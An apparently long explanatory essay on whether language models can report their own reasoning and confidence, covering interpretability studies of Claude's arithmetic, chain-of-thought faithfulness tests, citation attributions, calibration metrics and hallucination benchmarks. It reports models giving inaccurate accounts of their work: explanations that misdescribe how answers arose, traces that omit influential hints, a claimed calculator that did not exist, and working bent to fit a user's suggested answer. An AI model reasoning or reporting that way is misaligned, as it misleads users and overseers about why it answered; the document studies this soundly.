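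Researchers could instead compare a model's answers with the probability it gave each word just before writing it. They could repeatedly ask a model to name any animal and, after each reply, ask whether it had meant to say that word. Suppose it answers yes for 80 of 100 words to which it had given a high probability, and for 30 of 100 to which it had given a low one. A second model that reads the same conversations might answer yes for 75 and 40. The gap between high- and low-probability words is then 50 percentage points for the first model and 35 for the second. The extra 15 points would be evidence that the first model has information about itself that the second lacks.

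The model might still have got this advantage by simulating itself. To rule that out, the researchers would have to change the stored states, as Lindsey did, and check that the model's answers changed with them.

To test this with "kiwi", researchers would need to find the states that distinguish the bird from the fruit in the model's own sentence, swap one for the other, and check both what the model writes next and what it says it meant. If the swap changes "I meant the bird" to "I meant the fruit" and also leads the model to have Kim peel the kiwi, the explanation and the story depend on the same state. If the swap changes only the explanation, as with the Spanish passage, the model is describing a state that doesn't control how it uses the word.

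## Do the reasons a model gives match what produced its answer?

Suppose a user asks a model whether 1,001 is a prime number. The model says no, and when she asks how it knows, it points out that 7 × 143 = 1,001. This proves the answer, and she can easily check it. But the model may have said no only because its training text contained similar sentences about 1,001, and it may have found the factors only after she asked how it knew.

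The factors are good grounds for the answer even if they didn't cause the model to give it. Conversely, if a model wrote "Peano" because a user had suggested the name, "you suggested it" would accurately explain the answer but be a poor reason to believe it.

Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it matches what produced the answer. A reader can often judge whether a reason supports a claim just by thinking about it, but to judge faithfulness, someone has to look inside the model, or change the supposed cause and see whether the answer changes.

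### How a model added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, computes its answers. They built a second network that imitates the model but is easier to interpret, because many of its units each respond to one recognisable concept. They traced how these units, called features, affected each other and the answer. They tested their conclusions by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

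When the model added 36 and 59, it used two routes at once:

- On the approximate route, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92.
- On the last-digit route, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activated a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The model wrote 95, the number close to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, and it is a good justification for 95. But when the researchers traced how the model had produced the answer in this conversation, they found the same two routes as before.

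The explanation was partly right, since the model did use a memorised result for 6 and 9, but it was wrong about how the model reached the 9 in 95. Lindsey and colleagues think this happened because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but developed its own method of adding during training without anyone describing that method.

The evidence for the last-digit route is fairly strong. The same feature was active when the model predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which requires adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. It is harder to rule out that the model also did something like carrying. The researchers say their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try,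 and that even then it captures a small fraction of what the model does.

Other models may add differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of helix and add them with a "Clock" algorithm. Any of these models could presumably also recite the school method.

The model explained its sum after giving the answer, so the explanation can't have produced the answer. A reasoning trace comes before the answer and could produce it. Lindsey and colleagues examined three examples of step-by-step working, and only one was faithful. In that one, the model had to find the square root of 0.64, and it used the square root of 64, as it said. In another, it had to find the cosine of 23,423 and wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had no calculator and seems to have guessed.

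In the remaining example, the model had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user said he had worked it out and got 4. The model divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's number, the model's working changed to fit the new one.

### Hints that models leave out

Tracing features takes a lot of work, so most studies of faithfulness change the prompt instead. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote explanations that made A look reasonable without mentioning the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that models trained to write reasoning traces often didn't mention hints that had changed their answers.

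In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) repeated this kind of test. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint towards an option it hadn't picked, such as that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its trace mentioned the hint. In three small models, at least 80% of these traces left the hint out, and nearly all did when it was hidden in the formatting of the prompt. Two larger models did somewhat better on one set of questions, where as few as 65% of the traces left it out.

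These models are fairly small or old, but the problem persists in much stronger ones. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven frontier models questions along with a user's suggested answer, and asked them to end each reply with a line naming any supplied information they had relied on. To test whether the suggestion mattered, they put each question to the model four more times without it. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model adopted it but gave that answer at most once in the four runs without it. They counted it as not influential if the model rejected it or gave that answer in at least three of those runs.

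Nine of the eleven models credited the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases in which it was influential. The other two did so more often, but they also credited suggestions that had made no difference:

| | Credited influential suggestions | Credited other suggestions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 66% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 53% |

Balanced accuracy averages how often a model credits suggestions that influenced its answer and how often it correctly leaves out the others. For GPT-5.5, these rates are 55% and 77%. A model that always credited the user, or never did, would score 50%.

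It matters that models leave out, in their reasons, suggestions that made no difference to the answer. If a user suggests Gödel and the model agrees, its agreement is some independent support for her belief if it would have named him anyway, but she learns nothing from its agreement if it named him only because she did.

The removal test can miss causes. A woman might believe a shop is shut both because her neighbour told her and because she saw the blinds down. She would have believed it without the neighbour's remark, but the remark may still be one of her reasons. Zhou and colleagues accept that a suggestion could likewise reinforce an answer without changing it. Their test measures whether the answer depended on the suggestion, which is probably what most users want to know.

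### Whether leaving something out is unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava accept that models often don't mention hints, but argue that this doesn't show the traces are unfaithful. A network's computation has so many interacting parts that any short account in words has to omit most of them, but the account can still be accurate about what it includes. They support this with three kinds of evidence.

In another test of faithfulness, Zaman and Srivastava took reasoning traces that didn't mention an influential hint and replaced each trace with three dots. If the answer then changed, the trace must have contributed to the original answer. The share of answers that changed varied widely between models and hints, reaching 60% for one small model and 72% for a larger one.

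They also drew many traces for the same question and estimated the chance that at least one trace out of k would mention the hint. With the hint about the professor, this chance rose to nearly 90% at k = 16 for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two small models. With the hints in the formatting, it hardly rose in the small models. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness.

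This seems to me the weakest part of their case. If each trace has a probability p of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of k traces does so is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each trace has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint (p = 0.13), the chance that at least one of 16 traces (k = 16) mentions it is about 0.89, so a model that leaves out the hint 87% of the time would do very well on this measure. With p = 0.005 the chance is only 0.08, so different values of p could also explain why the curves for some hints stay nearly flat. A user normally sees one trace and needs to know how likely it is to mention the hint.

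Their third argument is better. They separated the effect that a hint has directly on the answer from the effect that it has by changing the trace:

direct effect = P(B | question with hint, original trace) − P(B | original question, original trace)

indirect effect = P(B | original question, trace written with hint) − P(B | original question, original trace)

Suppose a model gives B a probability of 10% after the original question and trace. If adding the hint to the question raises this to 35%, the direct effect is 25 percentage points. If instead replacing the trace with the one the model wrote after seeing the hint raises it to 40%, the indirect effect is 30 points. Zaman and Srivastava used only traces that didn't mention the hint. With the hint about the professor, they found a clear indirect effect in all three small models on every set of questions. So these traces influenced the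 models' answers.

But a trace can help produce an answer and still mislead the reader about it. In the cosine example, 0.8 × 5 does lead to 4, so the written working may well have contributed to the final answer. The user would still be badly misled, because the model got 0.8 from his own suggestion. The indirect effect is good evidence of whether the model used the steps it wrote down, but the user needs to know about the suggestion to judge whether the model has confirmed his result. *Thought Branches*, a 2025 study, proposes investigating such cases further by restarting a trace from different points, which can show whether a hint distorts one particular step or slightly biases the whole trace.

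Zaman and Srivastava also used a language model to judge whether a trace mentioned the hint, and it made many errors. It found only 31% of the real mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. These errors nearly cancel out in the overall rate, but they make its judgments of single traces unreliable. The results of the first kind of test still held when the researchers kept only traces without any of the hint's words.

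### People who misreport their reasons

People also give false explanations of their own choices. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of several pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the right. They explained their choices by the quality of the stockings, and none mentioned the position.

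Psychologists call it confabulation when someone gives a false account without realising that it is false. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people in such cases infer a plausible cause for their behaviour, much as an onlooker would, rather than observing the real one. They are right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. The model's account of its sum fits this description well, because most people would guess that someone who added 36 and 59 did it by carrying.

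The comparison can make models look better or worse than they are. It shows that a false explanation doesn't require an intention to deceive, and that we can't dismiss a speaker's claims just because she is wrong about where they came from. But unlike the shoppers, people sometimes know how they reached an answer. A woman who adds 36 and 59 on paper knows that she carried the 1, because she wrote it down and remembers doing so. A model is similar if it writes out the carrying before it answers, although the cosine example shows that even written working can have a hidden source.

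### Training a model to explain itself

If models learn to explain by imitating people, developers might get better explanations by training them on accurate ones, but it is difficult to find out which explanations are accurate. Zhou and colleagues used their removal test to do this. They then rewrote only the last line of the model's reply, naming the information if the answer had depended on it and writing "none" if it hadn't, and trained the model on the corrected replies.

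Training raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 49% to 86%. Before training, the model credited none of the influential suggestions in the test. Afterwards it missed 14% of them and wrongly credited 14% of the others. A copy trained on replies with the last lines shuffled stayed at 50%, so the improvement didn't come from learning the format.

A model could score well here by saying the user's suggestion influenced its answer whenever the two match, but the user can already see whether they match. Zhou and colleagues therefore looked separately at answers that matched the suggestion, where this shortcut scores 50%. Their three main trained models scored between 69% and 82% on these answers. This is a real improvement, but the models' explanations would still often mislead a user.

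The training also had to target the text that users read. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning trace, its acknowledgement rate reached 74% in the trace but stayed at 50% in the final answer. Training on user suggestions alone made the model worse at crediting other sources, such as the output of a search tool. Training on four kinds of source partly carried over to new kinds, but it barely helped with answers that came from the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model.

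Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the trained models introspect. A model might have learned which questions are hard for it and credit the user on those. This could be useful to the user even if the model has no access to what happened in a particular case.

Two studies from 2025 come closer to testing such access. Before the experiment with Gregor Samsa's washing machines, Plunkett and colleagues ran a similar one on choices between things such as flats or loans. Their models could also report the unstated weights fairly well. Training on accurate reports made the models' reports more accurate still, including for choices that the researchers hadn't taught them to make. Li and colleagues trained models to describe their own internal computations, such as which words in a prompt had affected an answer. A model generally learned to explain itself better than another model learned to explain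 it, even when the other model was more capable, which is some evidence of privileged access.

Li and colleagues took their correct answers from existing methods for looking inside networks, so the training can pass on any mistakes in those methods. A model might also just learn to recite a new explanation, whatever method it used. For example, developers could train Claude to answer every question about addition by describing an estimate and a last digit, and it would recite this as readily as it now recites the school method. To find out whether its explanations were faithful, they would need to give it sums that it does in different ways and check that the explanation changes with the method.

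### Citations as reasons

Many chatbots search for documents before they answer, and cite a document to support each sentence. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the sentence, and faithful if the sentence depended on the document. A model can write an answer it learned in training and then cite a document that agrees, which makes the citation correct but unfaithful.

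In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested how a small open model chooses its citations. They gave it five passages and asked who played the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. It correctly named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then copied four words of its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a passage about an unrelated Batman cartoon. When they asked again, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

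Across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the altered passage in 9% to 15% of cases. On a fourth set, based on other web pages, it moved in only 3%. The added words must have caused these changes, because the model always picked its most probable token and would otherwise have repeated its original answer and citation. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of the model that other researchers had trained to find correct answers by searching, and none did detectably better.

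These figures don't measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. After the change, the passage about the cartoon contains words that support the answer, and the instructions told the model to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing it could count as following instructions. A citation that didn't change might also be unfaithful, if the model had learned about Ledger in training. The experiment is stronger evidence that matching words can determine which source a model cites, even when a better one is available.

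Removing documents is a more direct way to test whether an answer depends on them. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a model that was asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It correctly answered that they did and cited the two right documents. The researchers then removed each of the ten documents in turn. One of the cited documents had little influence, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed the answer or the citations. This is a single case, and a change in the citations alone counted as an effect, so the result doesn't show that the answer depended on those seven.

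For many purposes, a correct citation is enough. A historian who remembers a date may look for a book that confirms it, and her readers lose nothing if she learned the date elsewhere. Whether an answer came from the cited document matters more when the document might change. Suppose a company's chatbot answers from memory that customers can return goods within 30 days, and cites the company's policy, which agrees. If the company shortens the period to 14 days, the chatbot may keep saying 30 and citing the policy.

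### When the reason is good but was not the cause

On the view that justifying a claim means taking responsibility for it, a speaker must give her listeners a reason that supports the claim, but it needn't be what first led her to it. A mathematician may guess a theorem from a picture and prove it a year later. On Brandom's account, the proof entitles her to the claim. The factors of 1,001 could likewise justify a model's answer, provided that someone takes responsibility for it, which Sparrow and Flenady think only a person can do. If the mathematician adds that she relied on the proof from the start, that further claim is false and she should withdraw it.

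This view also requires a speaker's reason to matter after she gives it. Suppose a user refutes a model's argument, and the model keeps offering new arguments for the same answer. Each may be worth considering. But if refuting them never affects the answer, the model isn't treating its reasons as something that could oblige it to give up that answer.

On the view that only measured reliability counts, how much the user should trust the answer 95 depends on how often the process behind it gives the right total. An explanation that played no part in that process doesn't change its reliability, whether the explanation is a false story about carrying or a good reason. A good reason can still help the user if she can check it. Once she has multiplied 7 by 143 herself, she can rely on her own arithmetic instead of the model's track record.

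But the model's explanation about carrying matters if she uses it to predict the model's mistakes. A child who sometimes forgets to carry will go wrong only in sums that require it. A model whose rough estimate is off could also write 83 for 31 + 42, where there is nothing to carry. If she believed the model's explanation, she might not think to check that sum.

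## Does stated confidence track a model's own errors?

If a user can't tell from a model's explanation which of its sums are likely to be wrong, she can ask it to state its confidence in each one. The stated confidence helps her find the mistakes only if it is lower for the wrong sums than for the right ones.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model gives 80% confidence for every answer, and 80% of its answers are right. It is perfectly calibrated, because its stated confidence matches how often it is right. But users can't tell from that confidence which answers are wrong, because it is the same for all of them. The model has no discrimination, meaning that its confidence is no higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

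The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. A tester sorts N answers into groups with similar stated confidence and finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of answers that are right. She then averages the gaps, giving more weight to groups with more answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in group b − average confidence in group b|

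Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, and an ECE of 0 is perfect.

For discrimination, researchers often use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. To draw the curve, they try every possible cut-off for confidence and plot the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it. The area under the curve equals the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half:

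AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ × P(c_right = c_wrong)

AUROC is 1 when confidence is always higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and 0.5 when confidence is unrelated to correctness. A model that always gives 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of 0 but an AUROC of 0.5, because every comparison between a right answer and a wrong one is a tie.

A model can also have poor calibration and fair discrimination. Suppose it gives 95% confidence for 100 answers, of which 70 are right, and 80% for another 100, of which 30 are right. The gaps are 0.25 and 0.5, so the ECE is 0.375. A random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one 49% of the time and ties with it 42% of the time. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70. Replacing the two confidence figures with the observed accuracies, 70% and 30%, reduces the ECE to 0 but leaves the AUROC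 at 0.70, because right and wrong answers within each group still have the same confidence.

### True or false

Early results were encouraging. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed models a question with a proposed answer, such as George Washington for the first president of the United States. The model had to choose between "(A) True" and "(B) False", and the researchers took the probability of "(A)" as its confidence. They first tested equal numbers of right and wrong answers from multiple-choice questions, and a model with 52 billion parameters was quite well calibrated. They also used this format for answers that models had written themselves.

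The models did worse when the choices included "none of the above". After reinforcement learning from people's ratings, their calibration looked very poor, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely repaired it. With two options, this divides the logarithm of the odds by 2.5, so a probability of 99% becomes about 86% and one of 90% becomes about 71%, while the order of the probabilities stays the same. The reinforcement learning therefore seems to have exaggerated the models' confidence more than it destroyed the information in it.

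### Confidence in words

Chatbot users rarely see token probabilities, so they rely on what the model writes. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that the confidence chatbots state in words can be better calibrated than their token probabilities, though still too high. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a 2026 survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues, describes overconfidence as well documented, especially in small models and on hard questions.

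In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the main models answered 16% to 29% of ten-option multiple-choice questions correctly, and all of them overstated their confidence. The worst failures came when a model stated high confidence even though it had spread its probability over many options, which suggests that it was unsure.

A small model may hardly vary its stated confidence. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, 1,000 trivia questions. It gave nearly the maximum confidence 97.7% of the time, although only 57% of its answers were right. Its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.554. Simple classifiers that Cacioli trained on the model's hidden states scored between 0.62 and 0.84, so the hidden states contained information about which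 answers were right, but the stated confidence reflected little of it.

Cacioli tried to train the model to use this information. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 other questions, counted the right ones, and trained the model to say "95%" when all ten were right and "5%" when none were. His planned experiment failed because he had kept only questions whose most common answer was right, which left almost no examples of low confidence in the training data. When he restored the questions he had excluded, the AUROC on new questions rose to 0.774. A copy trained on shuffled confidence figures stayed at 0.501.

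The retrained model almost always stated its confidence as either 5% or 95%. It was right 22% of the time when it said 5% and 77% of the time when it said 95%. Its overall accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points. Cacioli treats the improvement as exploratory because he changed the method after seeing the first result.

Results for larger models vary widely with the task. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, report AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for models from two families on 100 trivia questions. These scores are high, but they rest on only nine wrong answers from one model and eight from the other. When the researchers reworded their question about the same answers, the stated confidence changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. The rewording would have changed 4% to 9% of decisions for a user who accepted only answers with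 a confidence of at least 0.8.

At the other extreme is *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), in which six models had to pick out the text a teenager had written. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the older GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. The models' average confidence ranged from 62% to 88%, and a stated confidence was much more useful for identifying the model than for predicting whether its answer was right. This task may lead to confident mistakes because a stereotype of how teenagers write can easily point to the wrong text.

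The choice of scale also affects how informative a model's stated confidence is. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Dai in which over 75% of the confidence figures on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three values. A scale from 0 to 20 consistently made the figures more informative about which answers were right.

### How a model arrives at the number

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model works out its stated confidence only when asked for it, or assesses each answer as soon as it has written it and retrieves that assessment later. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B.

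The researchers gave the model a trivia question, the model's own answer, a line break, and then a request to choose a confidence level. At the line break, the model has processed the question and answer but not the request. If its confidence is already present there, changing the hidden state at that token should change the confidence it reports.

The model's stated confidence fell when the researchers replaced this hidden state with one from a question on which the model had been unsure, and rose when the replacement came from a question on which it had been confident. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had much less effect, so the state carried some information about confidence and not only about the content of the answer. Swaps at the next token had no such effect.

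In another test, with a shorter prompt, the researchers stopped the model from looking back at the question and answer while it chose a number from 0 to 9. The number changed about 10% of the time, no more than in a control. When they stopped the model from looking back at the line break instead, the number changed about 21% of the time. The model therefore seems to retrieve an earlier assessment, but it probably has other ways to arrive at the number, since most of the numbers stayed the same.

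This assessment draws on more than the token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. Altering the hidden state just before the answer, which determines the probabilities of the answer's first token, had no effect on the stated confidence.

A separate assessment could in principle catch a wrong answer that the model wrote with high probability. In this experiment, however, stated confidence predicted errors slightly less well (AUROC 0.71) than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens did (0.75), and it was mostly not based on that log-probability.

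Kumaran and colleagues describe the model as assessing how well its answer fits the question. Another model could also assess this from the text alone, so a model's stated confidence can come from a real internal state without reflecting anything particular to that model.

### A shared sense of difficulty

Suppose a model states less confidence about a minor poet's birthday than about the capital of France. Its confidence will track its errors fairly well, because most models get the capital right and the birthday wrong. To find out whether its confidence also reflects the model's own strengths, a researcher has to compare it with other models.

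Moran and Whiting did this with 20 models in their May 2026 preprint, *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. The models ranged from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, and Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro, along with models from DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and Qwen. The study therefore doesn't cover the models that lead the rankings in late 2026.

The questions came from six benchmarks, on general knowledge, academic subjects, legal contracts, scientific programming and two levels of competition mathematics. For most of them, Moran and Whiting held back some helpful material, such as the encyclopedia passage that contained the answer. They asked each model whether it could answer correctly without this help, recorded a yes or no, and then tested whether it could. In another version, they told a model that it had answered correctly with the help and asked whether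 it could have done so without it. The pattern of agreement between models was much the same in both versions.

Yes-or-no answers are hard to compare across models because some models answer yes far more often than others. For example, two models could rank 100 questions in the same order of difficulty, but one might answer yes to the easiest 80 and the other to the easiest 40. Their answers would differ on 40 questions, and the ordinary correlation between them would be only 0.41. Moran and Whiting used the tetrachoric correlation instead, which assumes that each model has an underlying level of confidence and answers yes when it is above that model's own threshold. The tetrachoric correlation between these two models would be 1.

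One shared scale of difficulty accounted for about 55% of the variation in the models' underlying confidence on the general-knowledge questions and for 48% on the academic questions. A single scale fit the legal questions less well, since the leading scale accounted for 36% of the variation and the next one for 31%.

The shared scale only partly reflected real difficulty. On the general-knowledge questions, the correlation between the difficulty the models predicted and the difficulty they had was 0.59. When Moran and Whiting kept only the questions on which between 10% and 90% of the models were confident and between 10% and 90% were right, the correlation fell to 0.23. The models were mostly recognising questions that nearly all of them could answer or nearly all of them would get wrong.

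Moran and Whiting then asked whether one model does better than another when it is more confident. For models A and B and each question, they calculated two differences:

confidence difference = c_A − c_B

performance difference = r_A − r_B

Here c is 1 if the model says it can answer and 0 if it says it can't, and r is 1 if it answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Kendall's τ, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, measures how strongly the two differences are associated. Its average over all pairs of models was 0.037 on general knowledge and 0.025 on the harder mathematics.

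Even these small figures overstate what the models knew about themselves. If a strong model is confident about every question and a weak one about none, the more confident model will usually do better, although neither has distinguished the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy, the link between confidence and correctness disappeared on every benchmark except the easier mathematics.

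The whole group of models often predicted a model's errors better than that model did. Moran and Whiting asked Claude 3 Haiku 20 times whether it could answer each general-knowledge question, and used the share of yes answers as its confidence. This predicted its success with an AUROC of 0.62, while the average of one such answer from each model reached 0.75. For GPT-4o, the figures were closer, at 0.73 and 0.75. The group average did better in six of the seven such comparisons, and the other was nearly a tie.

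If all models are less confident on the same questions, their confidence can still help someone who uses only one model decide which answers to check. It would be nearly useless to a program that sends each question to the more confident of two equally good models. Developers build such programs, and Moran and Whiting had them in mind.

The study has limits that could hide some self-knowledge. Two models that both say yes may differ greatly in how sure they are. Some general-knowledge questions also become ambiguous without their passages, which makes them hard for every model. Most importantly, the models had to judge whether they could answer before trying. The assessment that Kumaran and colleagues found forms after the answer and might contain information about the model's own errors that wasn't available earlier.

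### Solving the problem in order to judge it

On the easier set of competition problems, a model's confidence gave some indication of how it would do compared with another model, even when the two had similar overall accuracy. The average τ was 0.072, and some pairs exceeded 0.3.

Moran and Whiting traced this to pairs in which developers had trained only one of the two models to write reasoning traces. Half of these pairs had a τ above 0.129, while pairs of two reasoning models, or of two models without this training, showed no statistically significant link. Many of the reasoning models had started solving the problem when asked whether they could. For example, a model asked whether it could factorise 1,001 might divide by 7, find that this works and say yes.

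A student asked whether she can solve an equation could solve it first and then answer. Her answer would be reliable, but it would come from having just solved the equation rather than from a prior sense of her ability. Moran and Whiting wanted to measure that prior sense, so they exclude these cases. A user who only wants reliable confidence has no reason to exclude them, though each confidence report then requires a full attempt at the problem.

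Moran and Whiting counted the attempts with a simple program that looked for signs such as "therefore", mathematical notation and numbered steps. They checked a sample of its decisions by hand but had no independent record of which responses were attempts. They also found no link between pairs of reasoning models, which they treat as expected if both were solving the problems. This explanation is less convincing, because each model's attempt should still give that model some evidence of whether it will succeed. Two reasoning models may have differed too rarely for a link to show.

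### Writing falsehoods and recognising them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though his birthday is in autumn. They argue that such errors arise when a model can't distinguish true statements from plausible false ones.

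To make this precise, they divide plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones drawn from the training text and half are errors picked at random. A language model can take this test without answering any questions, because one can count it as accepting a statement if its probability of writing that statement is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

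error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in the test − |V| / |E| − δ

The factor of 2 is easiest to understand for an error that the model accepts. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model accepts an error only if its probability of writing that error is above 1/|E|, which is twice as much. A similar argument covers valid statements that the model rejects, and the last two terms allow for what that argument leaves out.

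These terms are often small. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small because there are far more wrong dates than right ones. δ compares the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts with their share of the training text. It is a rough measure of calibration, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps it low. If both terms are negligible and a model gets 10% of the test wrong, at least 20% of what it writes will be errors.

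Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other facts, so a model can only learn it from the training text. For facts like this, an earlier result by Kalai and Vempala predicts a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The theorem concerns a cut-off applied to a pretrained model's probabilities, not the model's reply when someone asks whether a statement is true, so it doesn't show that stated confidence must be poor. A model can also avoid errors by always writing "I don't know", although it would then imitate its training text badly. Further training could teach it to write this where it is needed. For example, it might learn that it doesn't know the birthdays of obscure people, even if it can't tell a right date from a wrong one.

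Kalai and colleagues think that this often doesn't happen because of the way developers test models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has a probability p of being right, its expected score is p, so a model should guess even when p is 0.01. If a wrong answer instead costs a point, the expected score is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

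This is positive only when p is above one half, so a model scores better by declining to answer when its answer is probably wrong. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising uncertainty, because they doubt that a few special hallucination tests can outweigh the rest. Moran and Whiting make a similar point about training on problems with checkable answers, where a model gets no more reward for admitting uncertainty than for making a confident mistake.

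### Declining to answer

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that penalises models for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. It has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. In November 2025, the best score was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero.

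Scores have risen a great deal since then. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark, published *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in which Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version drops questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the change of questions doesn't explain the rise.

The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that weren't fully right, including those in which the model declined. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon has 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68% of all questions. If the main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, we can work out roughly how two of the leading models divide their responses:

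| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but when it doesn't have the right answer, it usually gives a wrong one. In those cases, Gemini 4 Carbon usually declines or gives part of the answer. Excluding partly right answers, about 93% of the answers Gemini 4 Carbon gives are right.

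This is good evidence that Gemini 4 Carbon can tell, to some extent, which questions it would get wrong. If it declined questions at random, it would be able to get about 93% of all the questions right by answering every one, and no model on the list comes close to that. So it must mostly be declining questions it would have got wrong.

A low hallucination rate alone is much weaker evidence that a model's confidence tracks its errors. In an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranking, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model can get such a rate by declining nearly every question it can't answer, or by declining nearly every question, including those it could answer.

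### Telling self-knowledge from a sense of difficulty

Gemini 4 Carbon may be declining questions that look obscure, and any model could identify those. To test whether its confidence reflects its own abilities, researchers could compare it with another model of the same overall accuracy, using only the questions that one of the two can answer and the other can't. If confidence depends only on how hard a question looks, the more confident model will be correct on about half of these questions. If it were correct on 70%, that would suggest that each model's confidence reflects what it can do.

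But this could still be general knowledge. A model might have learned from its training text that it is good at programming and the other model at law, and anyone who had read the same text could make the same prediction. Researchers could avoid this problem by creating the difference themselves, as in the proposed experiment with the invented word "blick".

Researchers could train two copies of a model on facts about 200 invented towns. The first copy would learn the mayors of towns 1 to 100 and the rivers of towns 101 to 200. The second would learn the rivers of towns 1 to 100 and the mayors of the rest. Every town's name would be equally familiar to both copies, and every question about a mayor would look equally hard.

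The researchers would then ask each copy, in a new conversation, to say immediately how sure it is that it can name a particular town's mayor. Suppose the first copy is on average 90% sure for towns 1 to 100 and 30% sure for the others, while the second copy's averages are reversed. The difference could only come from what each copy had learned.

The copies would probably fail to learn the names of some mayors they had read about, and those mayors would provide the strictest test. If a copy was as confident about them as about the mayors it could name, its confidence would track which mayors it had read about rather than which ones it could name.

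## Can a model check its own answer without outside help?

A user can ask a model to recheck its answer and decide whether it is correct, instead of asking how sure it is. The value of this self-check depends largely on how many wrong answers the model marks as correct, as it did for the model that marked its own 100 answers.

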